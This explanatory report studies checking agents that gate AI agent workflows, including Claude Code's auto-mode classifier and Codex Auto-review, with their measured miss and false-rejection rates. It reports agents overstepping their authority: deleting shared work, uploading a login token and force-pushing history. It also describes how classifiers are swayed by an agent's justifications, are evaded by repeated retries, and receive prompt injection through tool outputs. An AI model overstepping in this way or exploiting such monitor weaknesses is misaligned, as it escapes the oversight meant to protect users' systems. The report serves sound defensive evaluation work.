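# Checking agents that gate multi-agent workflows: how they judge steps and where their judgement fails

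## What a checking agent decides and how its errors are counted

A checking agent is an AI model, or a separate call to the same model, that judges another AI agent's work and decides whether that work may go on. An agent here is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It reads files, runs commands or changes records, takes in the result, and continues until it declares the task finished. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) observes that in most software for building such systems, that declaration also ends the step, so the agent judges its own work. This matters more in a multi-agent workflow, where agents pass work to one another and every later step builds on any error that isn't stopped. A checking agent is one remedy, and a gate is the point where work must wait for the checking agent to accept it.

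### The parts of a gate

Suppose a staff member at an online shop asks an agent to remove the customer accounts left over from a trial in September. This working agent drafts a database command that deletes every account labelled "test". Before the command runs, a second agent, the checker, reads it. The shop's written rules allow deleting an account only if the request covers it. The draft has no date condition, so it would also delete test accounts that another team still uses. The checker rejects the draft and explains why. The working agent adds the date condition, the checker accepts the second version, and the command runs.

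The checking agent judges the exact text of the command, and its verdict does not apply to a different version. The code-hosting company GitHub follows the same principle with its AI reviewer, Copilot. Under the rules in GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), Copilot's approval of a proposed change lapses as soon as a developer adds new commits to it, as a human reviewer's would.

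The standard is whatever the checker judges against, here the request and the shop's rules. Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns*, a guide for software architects, describes a "maker-checker loop" in which one agent proposes work and another criticises it until it is acceptable. Microsoft classes the loop as a conversational design and advises against all such designs when there is no objective way to tell that the task is complete.

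A checker also needs evidence, and how much it gets can make a large difference. At the shop it might see only the command, or it might also see the layout of the database and a count of the rows that the command would delete. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) tested a checker on simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent changes orders and issues refunds. The checker read at most the last eight messages of the conversation, each cut to 300 characters, and had no access to the database. It was therefore judging the agent's account of the work. If the agent had failed to issue a refund and not detected the failure, its account would have been much the same as if it had succeeded. Bhardwaj and colleagues call a related fault self-attestation, in which a check applies a strict criterion to a value supplied by the party being checked.

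A checking agent usually accepts the work, rejects it with reasons, or escalates the decision to a human or a stronger checker. In practice there is a fourth outcome, in which the checker itself breaks. When a checker cannot read a file, the work may be bad or the checking program may have failed, and the two cases can look identical. Bhardwaj and colleagues count the fault against the work if the working agent was allowed to write the file, and treat it as a checker fault that needs repair if the file belongs to the checking machinery.

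A checking agent's verdict acts as a gate only if the workflow is set up to count it. By default, GitHub's Copilot leaves a "Comment" review, which does not count towards the approvals a change needs before it can enter the main code. Copilot also states whether it considers the change ready to approve, but that assessment does not count either. If the code's owner turns approvals on, Copilot can submit one that counts, though its judgement may be the same.

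The last part is a retry limit. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), an agent design modelled on the test stages of software engineering, requires every checker to have a finite number of rejections, after which the system stops and names the level that failed. In the pilot study, a checker that reviewed plans for answering questions rejected all five plans it saw, repeatedly objecting that the plan did not guarantee that one thing the search found would be the same as another. No plan can guarantee what a search will return, so no revision could have met this objection. The limit ended the retries, and the system went on without a plan.

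### Where gates sit, and what is not a gate

A gate can follow any step or sit at a handoff, where one agent's output becomes another's input. For example, if a separate agent at the shop compiled the list of accounts, a checker could examine the list before the drafting agent saw it. Other gates come before irreversible actions or before the final result reaches the customer. Software kits for building agents offer hooks for some of these positions. In OpenAI's kit, a check attached to a tool runs before and after every call to that tool. A check on an agent's output runs only if that agent is the last in the workflow, so an output check attached to an agent in the middle never runs.

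A gate at the end is the easiest to add, but it comes too late to prevent anything the agent has already done. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the checker ruled after the agent had finished, so a rejection withheld the result but left earlier refunds and cancellations in place. The checker was a gate for the result but only a monitor for the refunds, meaning a process that reads what an agent has done and reports it afterwards. In the shop's case, a gate would check the deletion before it happened rather than an hour later.

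OpenAI lets developers run an input check either before the main agent starts or in parallel with it. It recommends running the check first when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and in parallel when speed matters more than some wasted work. A parallel check can halt a run, but it does not undo what the agent has already done. OpenAI also lets developers pause the run when the model decides to make a sensitive tool call, such as cancelling a customer's order, until a person approves or rejects it.

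An adviser differs from a gate because work can continue whatever its verdict. For example, a developer can ignore Copilot's default comments and merge. A reward model is even less like a gate. It scores a model's outputs during training, and the training procedure shifts the model towards outputs that score well. Afoud and Wu point out that researchers call this verification too, but no particular piece of work waits for the score. A gate's mistake lets one bad command run, while a reward model's mistake slightly changes how the trained model behaves later.

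### Program checks and model judgement

Many of a gate's decisions need no language model. A few lines of code can refuse any deletion that lacks a condition, or run the command on a copy of the database and refuse it if it removes more than a hundred rows. But code cannot determine whether the condition expresses what the staff member meant. Afoud and Wu make the same division for software repair, where a program can establish that the change applies, the file parses and the tests pass, but a model has to judge whether the change fixes the reported problem or only satisfies the test that came with it.

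Program checks cost almost nothing to run and return the same answer every time. In Afoud and Wu's pilot they produced eight of the nine corrections, but this is only an indication, because the pilot used a small model and had 47 runs on five questions. A program check misses any error its author did not foresee. In the pilot, all seven program checks passed an answer that consisted of a literal placeholder, and the model judge caught it. An eighth program check, three lines of code, was then added to catch this error. Afoud and Wu suggest running a model judge during development and turning whatever it keeps catching into code.

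Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a worse case, a program written to detect invented legal citations. It built its search pattern from the list of genuine references, so a fabricated case in an unfamiliar series of law reports did not match the pattern, and the program never examined it. They call this vacuity, meaning that a check passes because the thing it should check is absent. An agent could even pass such a check by deleting its own work. The researchers found 47 such gates in their own catalogue, in code that had passed review and shipped.

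The two kinds combine well if an item has to pass both. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that adding a model judge to a program check in this way cannot increase the number of wrong items that get through, however poor the judge is, because the judge can only remove items that the program has accepted. An attacker who persuades the judge to accept a wrong item still has to get it past the program. A poor judge can do harm only by rejecting sound work.

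### Two kinds of error

A checker's false acceptance rate, *m*, is the share of wrong items that it accepts, and its false rejection rate, *f*, is the share of sound items that it rejects. Judging a checker requires both rates, because one that accepts everything has an *f* of zero and one that rejects everything has an *m* of zero.

What the shop wants to know is a different figure: of the commands that got through, how many are wrong? That depends on the working agent too. Suppose that the agent errs in 5% of its drafts (call this *e*), that the checker accepts 20% of wrong drafts, and that it rejects 5% of sound ones. Of 2,000 drafts, 100 are wrong and 1,900 are sound. The checker accepts 20 of the wrong drafts and 1,805 of the sound ones, so 20 of the 1,825 accepted drafts are wrong, or about 1.1%. In general:

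share of accepted items that are wrong = *e·m* / (*e·m* + (1−*e*)(1−*f*))

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for chains of model calls and restates it in odds. Passing one check multiplies the odds that an item is wrong by *m*/(1−*f*), which is about one fifth in the example. This form shows that a high rejection count proves little about a checker's value. A checker that rejects half of the wrong drafts and half of the sound ones multiplies the odds by exactly one, so it doubles the work without improving quality.

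The effect grows over a chain of steps. If a task takes ten steps, each with a 5% chance of error, and nothing checks them, all ten are right about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). If the checker reviews every step and each step is retried until it accepts, the chance of error per step falls to 1.1%. The chain then succeeds about 90% of the time and needs about eleven attempts instead of ten. Zhao and colleagues found that a yes-or-no check by GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, cost 0.874 times as much as the attempt it checked. At that price, the checked chain costs roughly twice as much as the unchecked one.

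The checker rejected 80 wrong drafts and 95 sound ones, so 54% of its rejections were false. A person handling those rejections might well switch the checker off, even though it had stopped four fifths of the wrong drafts.

The pattern reverses when the working agent is weaker. In the retail tasks of Zhang and colleagues, the agents failed in 137 of 229 episodes (about 60%). The checker rejected 83 of those failures (61%) and 16 of the 92 correct episodes (17%). Only 16 of its 99 rejections were false, so an operator who looked only at the rejections would have thought the checker excellent. But 54 of the 130 episodes it did not reject (42%) were wrong.

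The 5% error rate in the shop example is realistic, since Zhao and colleagues put GPT-6 Astra's error at 4.9% per step on a chain of arithmetic operations. The 20% may be optimistic. In *TeamBench* (2026), a test of agents in fixed team roles, checking agents accepted 49.4% of the work that failed an automatic grader and rejected 6.6% of the work that passed. If the example used those two rates, 2.7% of accepted steps would be wrong and the ten-step chain would succeed about 76% of the time.

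### Assumptions that often fail

For a single pass, the formula holds whenever *m* and *f* are measured on the kind of items the working agent produces, which is harder to ensure than it looks. Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired the gates in their catalogue, then tested them with 209 planted defects, and the gates caught every one. When they froze the gates and planted defects of a new type, the gates accepted 23.3% of them. The first test had measured how thoroughly the repairs covered the old defects. Similarly, a checker may catch most planted errors and still miss the working agent's own errors, because both models have difficulty with the same cases.

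The 90% figure for the ten-step chain assumes that every retry is as good as a first attempt. If the agent's 5% instead consists of steps that it gets wrong every time, each retry gives another wrong draft a one-in-five chance of acceptance. With no limit on retries, one is eventually accepted, and the chain's success rate falls back to 60%. Zhao and colleagues found something similar. The rate of wrong answers varied sharply between points in their chains, so a single average error rate did not describe their data.

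False rejections can cluster as well. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests how well language models write checking programs for agent tasks. Between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's false rejections came from programs that rejected every answer to their task, right or wrong. Retrying doesn't help against such a program. If the example's 5% of false rejections took this form, one step in twenty would have a checker that rejects everything, and a ten-step chain would meet at least one such checker 40% of the time and stall there. Overall success would be about 54%, lower than with no checker, although most failures would be stalled runs rather than wrong results. The usual defence is to limit retries and then escalate to a person, who can see that the checker is at fault.

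### When a gate pays

A gate is worth having when the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of its false rejections plus the cost of checking. Let *L* be the loss from a wrong item that gets through, *R* the cost of stopping a sound one and *c* the price of a check. Per item, the condition is

*e*(1−*m*)·*L* > (1−*e*)·*f*·*R* + *c*

This doesn't count the effort of redoing work that the checker rightly rejects, on the view that someone would have had to redo it anyway.

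A check can be expensive. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to have models check and revise an output, some of which use debates or repeated sampling, and found that a single one could multiply the cost of a step by up to 53.2 and its duration by up to 28.9. When one model gives a plain verdict, the losses from wrong verdicts usually matter more than the price of the check, and they determine how strict the checker should be. A developer can make a checker stricter by rewording its instructions or by requiring two accepting verdicts. Stricter checkers generally miss fewer errors but stop more sound work.

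The table gives the net benefit of three settings of the shop's checker over 10,000 commands, compared with no gate. The working agent is still wrong 5% of the time. Each check costs one cent, and a false rejection costs $1 of somebody's time. A wrong edit to a product description costs $2 to notice and reverse, while a wrong deletion without a backup costs $500. The rates and prices are invented.

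| Setting | Wrong items accepted (*m*) | Sound items rejected (*f*) | Reversible edit | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40% | 1% | +$405 | +$149,805 |
| Middle | 20% | 5% | +$225 | +$199,425 |
| Strict | 10% | 15% | −$625 | +$223,475 |

The lenient checker is best for the edit, and the strict one is worse than having no checker. The order is reversed for the deletion. The strict checker becomes better than the middle one once an accepted error does more than 19 times as much harm as a false rejection. A shop that uses the same checker for every command will therefore either interrupt its staff unnecessarily over product descriptions or lose accounts.

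Zhang and colleagues ran a calculation of this kind on their retail data, comparing the final check with a prewritten plan for each task. If each wrong result that gets through costs $2, the plan was worth more on their riskier tasks ($1.97 per episode against $1.53 for the check). At $200, the check was worth $97 and the plan $35. The check added less than one cent to the cost of each episode.

Their formula, however, counts a correct result as a success even when the checker withholds it, so false rejections cost nothing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that withheld work needs to be accounted for separately. The raw counts allow a rough correction. The checker stopped 83 wrong results and 16 correct ones. If a correct result is worth $20, the top of their range, and withholding it loses all of that, the 16 false rejections cost $320. If each wrong result costs $2, the 83 correct rejections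 save only $166, and the shop would do better without the check. The check breaks even when a wrong result costs a little under $4.

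## Claude Code's auto mode: a classifier that approves or blocks each action

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. It edits files, runs shell commands and calls outside services from a developer's machine. In manual mode, it asks for approval before most of these actions. According to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these requests. Developers who wanted fewer interruptions could confine the agent to a sandbox, which takes effort to configure, or turn off all checks. Auto mode is a third option, in which a second model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

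The design drew on Anthropic's internal log of incidents. Agents had deleted shared work after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a production database. In each case the agent was trying to help but went further than its user wanted, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch this behaviour and honest mistakes, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy. The classifier is also meant to block actions that an attacker has induced or that a model takes to pursue its own goals.

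### The path of one command

In one logged incident, a developer asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in the version-control system git, and it may exist on the developer's machine, on a server shared with colleagues, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete every branch that matched.

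In auto mode, Claude Code would first check this action against an allowlist. The list contains tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, and commands the user has chosen to always allow. Auto mode suspends the user's broadest rules, such as blanket permission to run Python, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Narrower rules stay in force, but Anthropic's configuration guide warns that even these can let a destructive option through unchecked. Users can choose to send every shell command to the classifier instead.

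The deletion is not on the list. It also does not qualify for the exemption for edits to files inside the project directory. Claude Code lets those edits skip the classifier because routine coding should not have to wait and developers can inspect and reverse the edits through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

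In March the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked in two stages. In the first, the model read the transcript and produced a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow, and was instructed to err towards blocking. If the answer was "no", the action ran. If it was "yes", the model read the same input again with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions passed the first stage, so the model reasoned only about the few that did not, and the second stage could reuse most of the computation from the first.

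The system therefore blocks an action only if both stages flag it. The reasoning stage reviews only the actions that the filter flagged, and can approve them. Compared with using the filter alone, this can only reduce false rejections and increase false acceptances. Requiring work to pass two checks has the opposite effect.

### Rules, exceptions and authorisation

The classifier's prompt is a fixed template with three slots that users can fill. The template explains how to work out what an action does. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier must judge the script's contents, and it must treat a chain of joined commands as one action. The slots hold the policy. One lists the code repositories, storage and internal services that the classifier should trust. By default, it trusts only the repository the agent is working in. Another lists actions to block, with more than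 twenty default rules against destroying or leaking data, weakening security, running untrusted code, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The last lists exceptions, such as installing packages that the project already declares.

Users write their entries in ordinary prose, as if describing their systems to a new engineer. The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, the project's standing instructions for the agent, so a rule written there applies to both the agent and the classifier. It ignores auto-mode settings stored inside the project folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise come with its own permissions.

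The classifier checks an action against the block rules, then the exceptions, then what the user has authorised. The programmer Simon Willison published many of the default rules at launch in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and they list deleting remote branches as destructive. The exception for local work covers files in the project, so it does not apply to a branch on a shared server. The template treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The developer asked for a clean-up but did not mention the shared server or a mass deletion, and may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Since the deletion is also irreversible, Anthropic expects the classifier to block it.

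The agent then receives the denial and the reason for it in place of the command's output. It is also told to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. It could delete only the local branches, or ask what the developer meant. If the developer replied "delete the remote branches that are already merged", a command that did exactly this could go ahead, because under the current rules a message that specifically describes an action overrides most blocks.

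### What the classifier does not read

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code strips out tool outputs and the agent's own prose. It removes the prose because an agent that oversteps can also write a persuasive justification, such as a claim that the user approved the target earlier. In the customer-service experiment of Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, the checker had little evidence besides the agent's account of its work.

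Tool results are also withheld from the classifier because they are the usual route for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page that the agent will read. This keeps the hidden instructions from influencing the classifier directly. A separate program scans tool results for such instructions, but it only adds a warning for the working agent and doesn't block anything.

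Anthropic tested the alternatives on its collection of overeager actions. Adding the prose and the tool results made the classifier perform worse, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and exposes the classifier to more of the agent's framing. The classifier made the fewest false acceptances when it saw only tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

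The drawback is that the classifier often cannot tell where a value came from or what state the machine is in. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier may not be able to tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. In the branch example, the classifier would receive the deletion pattern but not the list of branches, so it could not check that the pattern matched only old ones.

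*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests auto mode's pipeline on commands that look innocent but can do harm. For example, `make clean && make` is a common command for clearing out old build files and recompiling, but what it deletes depends on a file in the project. It may remove only the build files in one workspace and the source code and its history in another. The paper uses 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command runs a tool that also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode's pipeline, harm still occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% when the same working agent had no approval step. The pipeline blocked 3.9% of the safe twins.

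Wu and colleagues then replaced the classifier with an approver that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and reads a short report of the effects before deciding. Harm fell to 6.9%, and the approver blocked 2.0% of the harmless twins. Greater strictness could not have achieved this. In a separate test, the same approver model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins when it read the full conversation without the report. The classifier in the study was an OpenAI model placed in auto mode's pipeline, so 62.7% is not the error rate of Anthropic's own system. But if a harmful case and its twin differ only in code that the classifier never reads, a better model would still lack the information to tell them apart.

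Willison raised a related objection at launch, that the default exceptions let the agent install a project's declared packages, which offers no protection if an attacker has tampered with one. He prefers a sandbox, which restricts file access and network connections the same way every time, regardless of a model's output.

Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the evidence it lacked. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier receives the repository's current status before a git command that could discard unsaved work, and the system checks whether the destination of a push (an upload of code to a server) is public, private or trusted. The classifier still doesn't receive ordinary command output, so if the agent itself looks up whether a repository is public, the classifier receives the lookup but not the answer.

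Delegation is another case where the classifier could mistake the agent's choices for the user's. When the main agent starts a subagent to handle part of a job, its instruction takes the place of the user's message in the subagent's transcript, so whatever the main agent asks for looks fully authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the assignment before the subagent starts, when it can still tell that the request came from the main agent, and can block it. While the subagent works, each of its actions goes through the normal pipeline. When it finishes, the classifier reviews its full history of actions in case something it read has hijacked it. If the classifier finds a problem at this stage, it only adds a warning to the results.

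### Error rates and the limit on denials

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first contained real, harmless tool calls by its employees. The second contained overeager actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The third contained synthetic attempts to leak sensitive data.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
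|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls (10,000) | False rejections | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions (52) | False acceptances | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks (1,000) | False acceptances | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If nearly all of the 10,000 ordinary calls were harmless, the filter alone would have blocked about 850 harmless calls, and the reasoning stage reduced that to about 40. But the reasoning stage also released roughly 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the data leaks that the filter had caught. By the odds formula, the odds that an action is overeager fall to about one sixth of what they were once it clears the whole pipeline.

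The 17% is the most relevant of these figures and the least certain. It represents nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% would be 3.4 misses, so it is presumably an average over several runs, and the two stages differ by only five or six actions. The interval also accounts only for sampling error. The collection excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, and those may be the ones a classifier is most likely to miss as well. The interval for the synthetic leaks is much narrower, 4.4% to 7.3%, but it describes artificial cases.

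A false rejection usually leads to just one retry, since the agent is told the reason. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the human, or ends the process if no one is available. Scattered false rejections would almost never trigger this rule, because at a false rejection rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach twenty. A rapid run of denials suggests that the agent keeps attempting something dangerous, or that the classifier lacks a fact about its environment, such as which servers belong to the company. Describing the environment more fully fixes the second problem.

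The classifier protects less well against an agent that keeps trying. If a dangerous action has a 17% chance of getting through on each attempt, three independent attempts would have a 43% chance of succeeding at least once. Real retries are unlikely to be independent, though, and the denial message includes an instruction not to work around the block.

In *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a denial, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful. But false rejections alone could produce that figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless actions each would include a denial.

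### Consent that the user never gave

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a change to infrastructure, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes). The agent tried a force-push, which overwrites the history stored on the server, and the classifier treated the request as permission. In other cases it treated approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one.

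This is a failure of judgement, which more evidence about the machine might not fix. The classifier had the user's exact words and a template with instructions to read them narrowly. It found something that resembled consent but did not check whether that consent covered everything the action would affect. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Developers speak loosely, so a classifier that required exact wording for every risky step would block much of what they want.

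Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in April on this kind of request. They wrote 128 prompts for tasks on running software systems, with a clear goal but an unclear target, extent or risk. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authority.

Part of the failure came from exempting project files from the classifier, which left 36.8% of the actions unchecked by it. In clean-up tasks, agents that lacked the expected command-line tool edited the files that recorded the system's state, and false acceptances reached 92.9%. Version control may reverse such an edit later, but it does not stop another program from acting on the file first.

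The classifier did poorly on the other 160 actions too. It accepted 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and 68.1% of the authorised ones, so on these cases its verdict gave practically no information about whether an action was authorised. Ji and colleagues chose the requests to be ambiguous and do not regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's 17%. The difference between the two results suggests that the classifier's error rate depends heavily on how precisely users express themselves.

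Anthropic later made sending code or secrets to an outside destination a hard denial, which the classifier is supposed never to waive, even with the user's consent. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. The other block rules are soft, meaning that a listed exception or an explicit request can override them. A hard denial still depends on the classifier recognising the action, but most of the misses did not come from failing to recognise danger. Companies that need a firmer barrier can write a permission rule in code, which blocks the action before it reaches the classifier.

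The soft rules have also changed. At launch they blocked pushes directly to a project's main branch, because these bypass review by colleagues. According to Anthropic's current guide, auto mode now allows such pushes by default in the repository where the agent is working, but still blocks force-pushes. A block that was correct in March can therefore be a false rejection now, so the March error rates apply only to the rules in place at the time.

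### Auto mode against human approvers

Whether a miss rate of 17% is acceptable depends on what the classifier replaces. By August 2026 users were approving 97% of permission prompts, which may only reflect that most commands are harmless. Anthropic suspects approval fatigue, in which users click "yes" without reading after many routine prompts. It points out that the same users reject 39% of Claude's plans, although they may do so for reasons unrelated to safety. In addition, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

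For a direct comparison, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the answer. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved. Anthropic reports that the testers refused 143 of these commands and that auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053. Auto mode alone stopped 800, and humans alone stopped 6. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

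| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands. Testers caught only 6 of these (about 5%), compared with 13.6% of all the dangerous commands. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have stopped 943 dangerous commands and missed 110, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

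The gain was disappointing mainly because the testers seldom refused anything. Even if their refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught only about 16 of the 116 missed commands, bringing the combined rate to about 90.5%. They caught fewer than that, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Some commands were apparently hard for both, which reduced the gain further.

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate did not change with session length. The testers' decline is better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate in ordinary use, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people rather than following the same person through a session.

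The study has limits that favour the classifier. Anthropic designed the study and sells the product. The testers worked on an artificial codebase, so a careless approval could not harm anything they owned. The vendor's commands replaced real prompts and were clearly dangerous, so they probably offered little that looked like consent, which is where auto mode tends to make mistakes. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands either side stopped, so the study compares catch rates but not false rejection rates.

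In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompting but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands. A comparison with habitual clicking is also weak evidence about how the classifier compares with a person who carefully reviews a few important actions. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for such a person, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems. Some customers divide the work this way. One Gusto engineer uses auto mode for most tasks but checks every call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure.

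### Evidence from real sessions and the move to other apps

That division of work complicates Anthropic's comparison of manual approval and auto mode in real use. In May and June 2026, Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to such analysis, and used a model to grade how much harm each action did and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

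If developers switch to manual approval for their riskiest work, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if the two kinds of approver are equally good. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how often each mode is flagged. Suppose that 63 in every 100,000 sessions contain serious harm in either mode, and that the safety systems flag all of them. If the systems flag 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 2,625 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%. Auto mode might well attract more flags for lesser reasons, since a blocked attempt stays in the session's record even when nothing went wrong. Without the flagging rates, the comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer but cannot establish it.

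Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the system with synthetic attacks for two weeks. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement went beyond the examples that Apollo had shared. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

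In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, which also covered OpenAI's Codex, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This is weaker evidence for the classifier than it appears, because the average success rate against those models was only 0.09% even with all permission checks off. As Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ajar*, a model that ignores an injected instruction never proposes the attacker's action, so such tests don't show whether the gate would have allowed it. They propose giving the gate such actions directly, whether or not the agent would have proposed them.

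Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most other Claude apps for the individual and team plans. The published error rates all come from Claude Code, where many mistakes are edits that version control can undo. Messages to other people are harder to take back, and the manager of the platform engineering team at one customer, Garner Health, had already configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages on his behalf.

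## Codex Auto-review and Chrome's User Alignment Critic: what the checker is allowed to see

Auto mode's classifier does not read command output, which protects it from instructions hidden there but also deprives it of useful facts. OpenAI and Google give their checkers different access. The checker in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reads much of what the working agent has read, while the one in Google's Chrome browser never reads web pages.

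### Review at the edge of the sandbox

Codex works inside a sandbox enforced by the operating system. By default it can read files, edit those in its workspace and run local commands, but it has no network access and cannot write elsewhere. It must ask for permission to do more. Until April 2026, developers could only answer these requests themselves or choose Full Access, which removes the limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a third option, in which a separate agent answers the requests.

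OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation lists the requests that go to this reviewer, including commands that need to run outside the sandbox, blocked network connections, edits to files outside the workspace, calls to connected apps that require approval, and the agent's visits to new websites. Anything the sandbox permits runs without review.

Auto mode would send a shell command to its classifier even if the command could do no damage outside the project. Codex lets such a command run without review because the sandbox limits what it can reach. But the sandbox doesn't check whether an action is the right one, so an agent could delete a day's uncommitted work in the workspace without requesting approval. Committed work would survive because Codex keeps the project's version-control folder read-only.

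Developers can also weaken the boundary by writing rules that let certain commands leave the sandbox without approval. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which is enough to run almost anything. Auto mode suspends rules this broad, but Codex leaves them in force. OpenAI advises developers to write narrow rules, such as one for a single test command.

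The reviewer judges each request it receives by the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the action's likely effect. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. A high-risk action needs sufficient authorisation from the user and must not match a rule that forbids it. The policy denies critical-risk actions. It mainly targets leaks of private data, searches for passwords and other credentials, lasting damage to security settings, and irreversible destruction.

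### What the reviewer reads and what a denial does

The reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened transcript, which typically contains the user's messages, the progress updates the agent showed the user, and the relevant tool calls with their outputs. In the earlier example of deleting old branches from a server, the reviewer would probably have the list of branches and could check the deletion pattern against it. It can also look up missing facts with read-only commands, although OpenAI notes that it rarely does.

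The transcript omits the agent's hidden reasoning but includes the agent's explanations of its own actions. In *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, Cunningham describes an early revision of the code that kept the agent's written justification in the request and only stopped Codex from repeating it elsewhere in the prompt. Such text can sway a checker, and auto mode's classifier never receives it.

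After a denial, Codex gives the agent the reason and tells it not to pursue the same result by another route. The agent must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last fifty reviews. Both counts include only reviews from the agent's work on one user message. The second limit covers an agent whose denials alternate with approvals, since any outcome other than a denial resets the first count.

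A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The retry still goes to the reviewer, which sees the user's approval but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users waive the rule in question.

Codex does not run an action if the review cannot start, produces unreadable output or takes too long. It reports timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout does not prove the action unsafe, so the agent has no reason to abandon a sound plan. In *Add guardian approval MVP*, the change that introduced the reviewer, the reviewer fell back to the working agent's model if GPT-5.4 was unavailable.

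### What 10,000 actions show

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the system with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have caused 720 interruptions instead of three, so the reduction was 240-fold, in line with the roughly 200-fold reduction that OpenAI reports overall.

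These proportions depend on what a company lets Codex do without review. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a setup that adds known development folders to the sandbox and lets common read-only commands run outside it without approval. A company that allowed less would send more requests to the reviewer.

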